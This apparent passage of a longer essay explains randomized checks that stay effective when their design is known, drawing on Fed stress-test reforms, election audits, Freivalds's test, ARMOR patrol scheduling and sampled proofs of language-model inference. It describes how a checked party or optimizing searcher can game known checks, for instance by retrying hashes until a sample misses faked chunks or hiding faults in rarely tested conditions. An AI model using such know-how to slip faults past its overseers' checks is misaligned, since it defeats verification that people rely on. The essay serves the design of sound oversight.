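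Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued that the test had always lacked transparency and made capital requirements too volatile. In testimony to the Senate, Bowman (2026) said that the proposed changes would correct shortcomings in the models, and that the public could comment on significant later changes before they took effect. In February 2026, the Fed froze the banks' existing buffers until 2027. Bowman said in the announcement (Federal Reserve, 2026) that waiting for comments would let the Fed correct any deficiencies before calculating new buffers.

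Governor Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor as vice chair, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicts that banks will move into assets whose risk the published models underestimate, adjust their balance sheets temporarily, and buy hedges that reduce losses in the test but that they could not realistically keep in a crisis. Barr says the Fed acknowledged in the proposal that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. The Fed also could not reverse the decision if it did too much harm, because banks would already know the models.

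Barr expects banks to object in their comments where a model overstates their losses, but not where it understates them. If the model is treated as a checker, banks would be reporting its wrong rejections and not its wrong acceptances. Public comment could therefore make the models more accurate where banks complain but leave the faults that matter most for safety uncorrected.

Some of Barr's objections would apply even if no bank tried to game the tests. A yearly round of publication and comment could make the models slow to change, much as happened with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Banks might also rely on the Fed's risk models and neglect their own, which Barr calls a "model monoculture", and crowd into the assets that the Fed's models favor. They would then miss the same risks as the Fed. When the Fed froze the buffers, Barr dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer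 Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026) and described the freeze as the stagnation he had expected.

Barr also objected to changes in the models themselves. He calculates that the new credit, market and operational risk models would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by roughly one percentage point, or about $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of that increase. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the revenue model relies partly on banks' estimates, which they now have a reason to inflate.

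Randal Quarles, a supporter of openness and an earlier vice chair for supervision, conceded in 2018 that some banks might make trades only to look better in the test. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes his view that supervisors could guard against this through regular examinations and by watching how portfolios changed. Such examinations would be a second check, and they would have to catch risks that the stress test misses. Neither side has measured how much gaming would result from publication, so they disagree mostly about how well examiners would catch those risks.

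One part of the proposal would make gaming harder by moving the date of the Fed's snapshot of each bank's portfolio from December 31 to September 30. For the 2026 test, the Fed proposed its scenarios in October 2025, which left banks about two months to rearrange their holdings to suit those scenarios. If the snapshot comes first, a bank can't adapt to that year's scenario, just as the AI system can't revise a controller it has already submitted. The bank can still adapt to the published models, which will be much the same the following year.

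The Fed finalized the changes on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules largely follow the proposals, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Bowman said the rules would preserve the test's strength by keeping it transparent and sensitive to risk. Barr, who cast the only vote against them, warned that they would significantly weaken both the test and the banks' ability to withstand a crisis.

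The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly volatility of capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging two years of results could halve the volatility on its own. The average changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one from two years before, so if results fluctuate randomly around a steady level, its typical change is half as large as that of a single year's result. Once averaging begins in 2028, a bank will know one of the two results in its next average a year ahead, even if it learns nothing more about the models.

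Under the final rules, banks with large trading operations also face two market shocks a year, and the larger loss counts. This resembles the remedy of using more scenarios, but it will add little if the two shocks are as alike as the two recession scenarios of 2014. The harsher shock would then set the result for nearly every bank, and the other would probably miss the same risks.

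## Random checks that stay effective when their design is known

The Federal Reserve kept the design of its test secret, meaning the equations and modeling choices its staff had made. Anyone who knows how such staff work, or has seen a few years of results, can guess part of a design, but they can't guess a random draw this way. Suppose the Fed published a thousand recession scenarios, recorded the banks' portfolios, and only then chose ten scenarios at random for the test. A bank could know all thousand and still be unable to predict which ten it would face.

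A developer who chooses checks at random sets the probabilities, and so can calculate the chance that any fault they can describe will pass. A searcher that knows the whole scheme but not the result of the draw can do no better than pick the fault most likely to pass. To estimate that chance for a secret design, the developer would have to guess the population of plausible checkers, which the searcher may know better.

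### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long distinguished between keeping a system's design secret and keeping its key secret. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883) that a military cipher's tables, codebooks and devices should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The cipher could still depend on a secret key, which its users agree on and can change. An army that gives secret codebooks to many officers risks losing one in every engagement. Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that it could teach openly in military schools and that neighboring countries could copy.

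The mathematician Claude Shannon later stated the principle as "the enemy knows the system". In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) draws the broader lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a security system should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily. By that standard, a simulator is a poor secret. Replacing a leaked one may take months, compared with seconds for a dice roll, and the same engineers will probably make many of the same choices again.

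A cipher key still has to stay secret for as long as the messages matter, and Kerckhoffs warned that an army could not count on changing its keys at will during a long campaign. A developer has an easier task if they draw the random checks after the searcher has submitted its candidate, because there is no secret to steal before the draw.

### Drawing after the candidate is final

Some American states check their election results this way. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023), most counties must upload a list of their ballots and the machine's record of each one by the tenth day after the election. Each file comes with a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die to produce a number of at least 20 digits. A published program uses this number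 to select ballots, and a board with members from both major parties compares them with the machine's records. Even someone who has known the procedure for years can't know which ballots it will select until the counties have committed to their results.

Colorado officials rolled 20 dice, one for each digit, for the post-election audit of the 2025 election, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*. Texas began its first statewide audit of this general type in November 2026, and 16 states already use such audits, according to Radcliffe's *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026).

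Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, show what goes wrong if the order is not enforced. Their system lets a customer check that a company ran the language model it promised. The company divides the computation into chunks and cryptographically seals the numbers passed between them so that they can't be changed later. It then proves that a random sample of the chunks is correct. For TinyLlama, a small model, sealing everything and proving 7 of 47 chunks took 277 seconds, while proving all 47 took 1,256 seconds.

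Computing the sample from a hash of the sealed numbers is convenient because it needs no separate source of randomness, but the company can do the same computation. It can fake part of the work, see which chunks the hash selects, then change the fake slightly and repeat until the sample misses the faked chunks. In a test with GPT-2, an older small model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If 2 of 25 chunks are false and the hash selects 20, a company with only one attempt would escape detection one time in 30. With unlimited attempts, it would need about 30 on average, which takes less than half a second.

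Each of these attempts is in effect a query, so Lim and Yong require the random number to come from an outside source, after the company has registered exactly one set of sealed numbers for the job. If the company could register several sets and pick one after the draw, or abandon an unlucky draw and start over, it would regain the advantage. Replacing the verifier's random choices with a hash can also fail in subtler ways. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) found an attack on a standard protocol that does this. All earlier examples of such failures were protocols built to fail.

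### Freivalds's test

In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a random check that works equally well against every possible wrong answer. It tests the claim that a matrix C, a square table of numbers, is the product of two other matrices, A and B. Checking this by multiplying A and B in the ordinary way takes n³ multiplications for matrices with n rows, or a billion if n is 1,000.

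Freivalds's test checks whether C equals AB, where all three are n × n matrices. The checker tosses a coin for each column of C to make a vector r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C equals AB, the two always agree. Each trial multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes about 3 million multiplications when n is 1,000.

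For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). Suppose C instead has rows (4, 4) and (11, 7), so its second row contains two errors that cancel when added. There are four possible vectors.

| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 11) | Fail |
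| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (4, 8) | (4, 7) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (2, 3) | (8, 18) | (8, 18) | Pass |

The wrong matrix C passes half the time. A checker that always compared row sums would in effect fix r = (1, 1), and anyone who guessed this could always get C accepted.

No wrong matrix can do better than one half. Alexandrova and Lei (2013), in *CSE525*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Washington, give the proof. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The test can pass only if row i of D multiplied by r gives zero:

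d_i1 r_1 + d_i2 r_2 + … + d_in r_n = 0.

Once every coin except the one for r_j has been tossed, the other terms have a fixed total. Since d_ij is not zero, at most one value of r_j can make the sum zero, and the last coin gives that value with probability at most 1/2. This holds no matter how C was chosen, as long as it was chosen before the coin tosses.

A wrong C passes k independent trials with probability at most 2^−k. Twenty trials bring this below one in a million and use about 6% of the multiplications in the direct method. The population of checkers here is the set of all 2^n vectors, and at most half of them miss any given wrong matrix. Knowing this population perfectly therefore gives a searcher almost no advantage.

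Drawing the entries of r from d values instead of two lowers the bound for one trial to 1/d, if the arithmetic is modulo a prime d. This makes the test attractive for checking the large matrix products inside language models when another company runs the models. *Maverick* (2026), which deals with such outsourced computation, notes that the test saves no work when the product is a matrix times a single vector.

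Random checks can also help people. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, model a person who makes more mistakes on harder calculations. In their matrix example, five small random checks meet the error targets, but multiplying the matrices directly with the same total effort does not. They assumed the difficulty of each task and did not measure it.

### Random samples and rare faults

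Few requirements have the neat algebra of a matrix product. Usually the best a developer can do is try the candidate under randomly chosen conditions. If a fault shows in a fraction ε of cases, the chance that it escapes m independent tests is

(1 − ε)^m.

For a fault that shows in 1% of cases, 300 random tests leave about a 5% chance of missing it. For a fault that shows once in a million cases, the same number of tests would miss it 99.97% of the time, and reducing that to 5% would take about 3 million tests. In general, a 5% chance of missing a fault requires about 3/ε tests, where ε is the fraction of cases in which the fault shows.

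Freivalds's test detects errors much more often than checking random entries does, because each trial involves every entry of the matrix. If one of a million entries is wrong, a single trial detects it half the time, while comparing 300 random entries with their correct values would find it about 0.03% of the time. Tests of a reactor controller don't have this advantage, because a controller that fails at one temperature may work perfectly at all the others.

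Lim and Yong's audit has the same weakness. For Llama-2-70B, a larger model, the sample covered 3 of 161 chunks, not counting two that the company always has to prove. The sample would therefore include a single false chunk only 1.9% of the time. A 50% chance of finding it would require 37 independent audits of the same corruption, and a 95% chance would require 160. Combining twelve customers' requests in one proof saves a lot of work, but the requests share one random sample, so they count as one audit.

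Elections are easier to check by sampling because a small number of errors rarely changes who won. In the Texas Senate race of 2026, the winner led by about 12 percentage points. One misread ballot can shift the gap by at most two votes, so machines would have had to misread at least 6% of ballots to reverse the result. If officials compared 50 random ballots with the machine's record of each, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those errors. With a lead of 0.2 points, they would need around 3,000 ballots for the same chance. Real audits use more elaborate formulas. Under Colorado's rule, officials keep drawing ballots until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. For statewide contests audited by this kind of comparison, the rule allows at most a 5% chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected.

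A searcher that knows how the developer samples can look for faults where samples are rare. In the earlier reactor study, feed temperatures are normally distributed with a mean of 66 degrees. A fault that appears only above 75 degrees shows up in about 0.07% of draws, so 300 draws miss it 80% of the time. If it appears only above 80 degrees, they miss it 99.99% of the time. The searcher can make the fault rarer without giving up its gain. For example, a controller can produce a little more every day by running close to a limit that matters only on the hottest days.

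### Weighting tests by harm

The developer can respond by testing dangerous conditions more often than they occur. Suppose that start-ups make up 0.1% of a plant's operation, and that one possible fault appears in every start-up. A second possible fault appears in 1% of ordinary running and does a hundredth as much harm. The next table gives the chance that each fault goes undetected in 300 tests, and the expected harm, which is that chance multiplied by the fault's harm (100 for the start-up fault and 1 for the other).

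| Share of tests on start-ups | Start-up fault escapes | Ordinary fault escapes | Expected harm, start-up | Expected harm, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 4.9% | 74 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 2.5% | 0.05% | 5.3% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Moving 2.5% of the tests to start-ups almost eliminates the greater danger and hardly affects the lesser one. A searcher optimizing for damage would then gain nothing by choosing one fault over the other. The overall pass rate no longer estimates how often the plant would fail in normal use, but the company can correct for this by weighting the pass rate under each set of conditions by how often those conditions occur.

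Weighting works only for conditions that someone has thought to list. The searcher can move to a candidate that fails only under a narrower combination, such as start-ups with hot feed and a sticking valve. If the candidate is software, the fault could in principle depend on one exact value of a 64-bit input, which a uniform random test would hit about once in 18 quintillion tries. To find such a fault, a developer would have to examine the code.

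### Choosing among checks as a game

A developer often has several checks but can run only one. Suppose the reactor company has time for either a heat test or a valve test, and the searcher can leave in either the hot-feed fault or the slow-valve fault. Each test catches one of the faults fairly well. The percentages are again invented.

| Fault | Passes heat test | Passes valve test | Passes the best random mixture |
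|---|---|---|---|
| Hot feed | 10% | 70% | 45% |
| Slow valve | 80% | 20% | 45% |

If the company always runs the heat test and the searcher predicts this, the slow-valve fault passes 80% of the time. If it always runs the valve test, the hot-feed fault passes 70% of the time. Now let the company run the heat test with probability p. The hot-feed fault passes with probability

0.1p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 − 0.6p,

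and the slow-valve fault with probability

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The searcher will choose the fault that is more likely to pass, so the company wants the higher of the two pass rates to be as low as possible. One rate falls as p rises and the other grows, so the best choice is p = 5/12, where both faults pass 45% of the time. The company can publish p without losing anything, because knowing it gives the searcher no reason to prefer one fault to the other.

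No other choice of probabilities would be better for the company, because a searcher that chose its fault by coin toss would pass 45% of the time whichever test the company ran. If the company instead chose its test by coin toss, it would do slightly worse, since the slow-valve fault would then pass 50% of the time.

If a slow valve did twice as much damage as a hot feed, the company should run the heat test only one time in six. The hot-feed fault would then get through 60% of the time and the slow-valve fault 30% of the time, so the expected damage from each would be equal. Randomizing makes the best use of a limited budget, but if the company could afford both tests every time, neither fault would get through more than 16% of the time, assuming the tests miss faults independently.

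### Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used the same reasoning against people who might watch them for weeks before an attack. They did not have enough officers to cover every road into the airport, and they used to alternate checkpoints from one day to the next, so anyone who noticed the pattern could tell when a checkpoint would be inactive. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the software that replaced this routine in August 2007 and began scheduling dog patrols that November.

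ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. The police choose a probability for each combination of checkpoints. The model assumes that attackers may know these probabilities, but not which combination will be drawn that day, and will choose the best target for themselves. Committing first can be an advantage. In a small example from the paper, a player who can't commit earns 2 points, while one who openly commits to choosing its move by coin toss earns 3.5, because the opponent's best response to the coin toss is better for the first player.

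The police also have to give some targets more weight than others. In another example, they have two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B matter much more than C. A likely schedule covers A and B on 70% of days, A and C on 15%, and B and C on 15%. This covers A and B on 85% of days each and C on 30%. An attacker who knows this can choose C, but would do less damage there.

Pita and colleagues compared this weighted schedule with one that gave every option the same probability. On one Friday, three dog units with weighted assignments scored 1.37 for the police, while six units with equal probabilities scored −1.47. These scores come from the same model that chose the weights, so they show how much the weights matter if the model describes attackers accurately. They don't measure how many attacks the police prevented. The best probabilities barely changed when the researchers varied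 the share of one of two attacker types from 10% to 90%, which is reassuring because nobody knows the true share. Officers made several arrests at the scheduled checkpoints, mostly of people trying to bring weapons in by car, but Pita and colleagues note that this was not a controlled experiment.

A computer makes the draw because people fall into patterns when they try to be random. Officers can override the schedule if, for example, they have a tip about a particular road, but overrides can make the schedule predictable again. If an officer rules out a checkpoint on road C in the example, the only remaining combination is A and B, and the schedule becomes completely predictable. ARMOR displays a warning when an override conflicts strongly with the calculated probabilities, but it leaves the decision to the officer.

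### What no draw can reveal

Choosing a checker at random can catch a fault only if at least one checker on the list can detect it. If every version of the secret simulator leaves out the same chemistry, a fault that depends on that chemistry passes all of them. Its chance of passing is Σ π(c) × 1 = 1, whatever probabilities the developer chooses. Choosing at random among a hundred such simulators would keep the searcher from knowing which one it faced, but the fault would pass regardless.

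Colorado's rule guards against a simple version of this problem by requiring counties to keep their ballot lists independently of the voting system. The program can draw only ballots that appear on a county's list. If the list came from the voting machines and they had lost a box of ballots, the random draw could never select a ballot from that box.

A flawless random check can still pass a computation that was the wrong one to run. Freivalds's test can establish that C is the product of A and B, but not that A and B were the right matrices to multiply. Lim and Yong ran into this problem in their own system, which uses a version of the language model converted to whole numbers. An early conversion of TinyLlama kept too little precision at one point, and the model wrote nonsense, yet a proof that the company had run this version correctly would have been valid. After they fixed the conversion,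 the converted model's top-ranked next word fragment matched the original's about 85% of the time. They had to measure this separately because no number of sampled proofs would have revealed it.

The same limit applies when a language model acts as the judge. Zhang and colleagues note that such judges are usually rated by average performance, which can hide systematic failures, such as favoring longer answers. Asking the judge about randomly chosen parts of a candidate would not help if the judge made the same mistake about every part. Zhang and colleagues count a check as evidence only if there is a known upper bound on how often a false claim can pass it, whatever strategy the other side uses. Checking a random choice among exact requirements meets this standard. If a conference schedule has to satisfy 200 requirements and violates one, checking one at random has at least a 1 in 200 chance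 of exposing the problem.

### Widening the family of checks

If all the checks share a blind spot, the developer has to add one that doesn't have it. One option is a simulator built from different data, such as plant records, which made the fouling fault much easier to catch in the earlier example. The company would have to obtain and clean the records, and if they came from plants unlike its own, the new simulator might reject sound controllers. Records also cover only what has already happened, so a plant that has never had a certain kind of accident has no data on it.

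A small pilot tank can test effects that nobody has written equations for, because the real chemicals react and leave deposits in it anyway. But building and running one is slow and expensive, especially if fouling takes months to develop. A small tank also loses heat more easily than a large one because it has more surface for its volume, so a controller that keeps it cool might still let the full-sized tank overheat.

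Hiring a second team of simulator engineers costs about as much as hiring the first and may add little, because separately trained programmers often fail on the same cases. People with different experience are more likely to catch what the first team missed. For example, the maintenance crew that scrapes deposits off the cooling surfaces knows about fouling without having read any simulation literature, though someone would still have to turn that knowledge into a test.

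Varying the simulator's assumptions at random over a wide range takes less work. Suppose that deposits can reduce the tank's cooling by 30%. If each run draws the cooling capacity evenly from between 50% and 100% of its normal value, 40% of runs will have cooling at least that weak, and a controller that fails under those conditions would pass all ten of ten runs only 0.6% of the time. The simulator catches the fault even though it doesn't model the deposits. The company will again reject some safe controllers, this time for failing under conditions that never occur. The runs would still miss an effect that doesn't resemble a change in any of the varied quantities, such as an unknown side reaction.

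Every added check is another chance to reject a good candidate. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a longer review is better at stopping false claims but gives a true claim more chances to fail. If each of ten simulators independently rejects 2% of sound controllers, running all ten would reject 18% of them. Running one chosen at random would keep this at 2%, but a fault that only one simulator can detect would then get through 90% of the time.

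Random selection is most useful when the best check is too expensive to run every time. The company could test one in five controllers in the pilot tank, choosing them by dice after they are finished. If only the pilot tank can detect the fouling fault, and it always does, a controller with the fault would pass 80% of the time. With the earlier penalty of 9 points for a rejection, that chance is too low to justify the risk, so the searcher would leave the fault out. The company would pay for only a fifth of the tank tests needed to check every controller.
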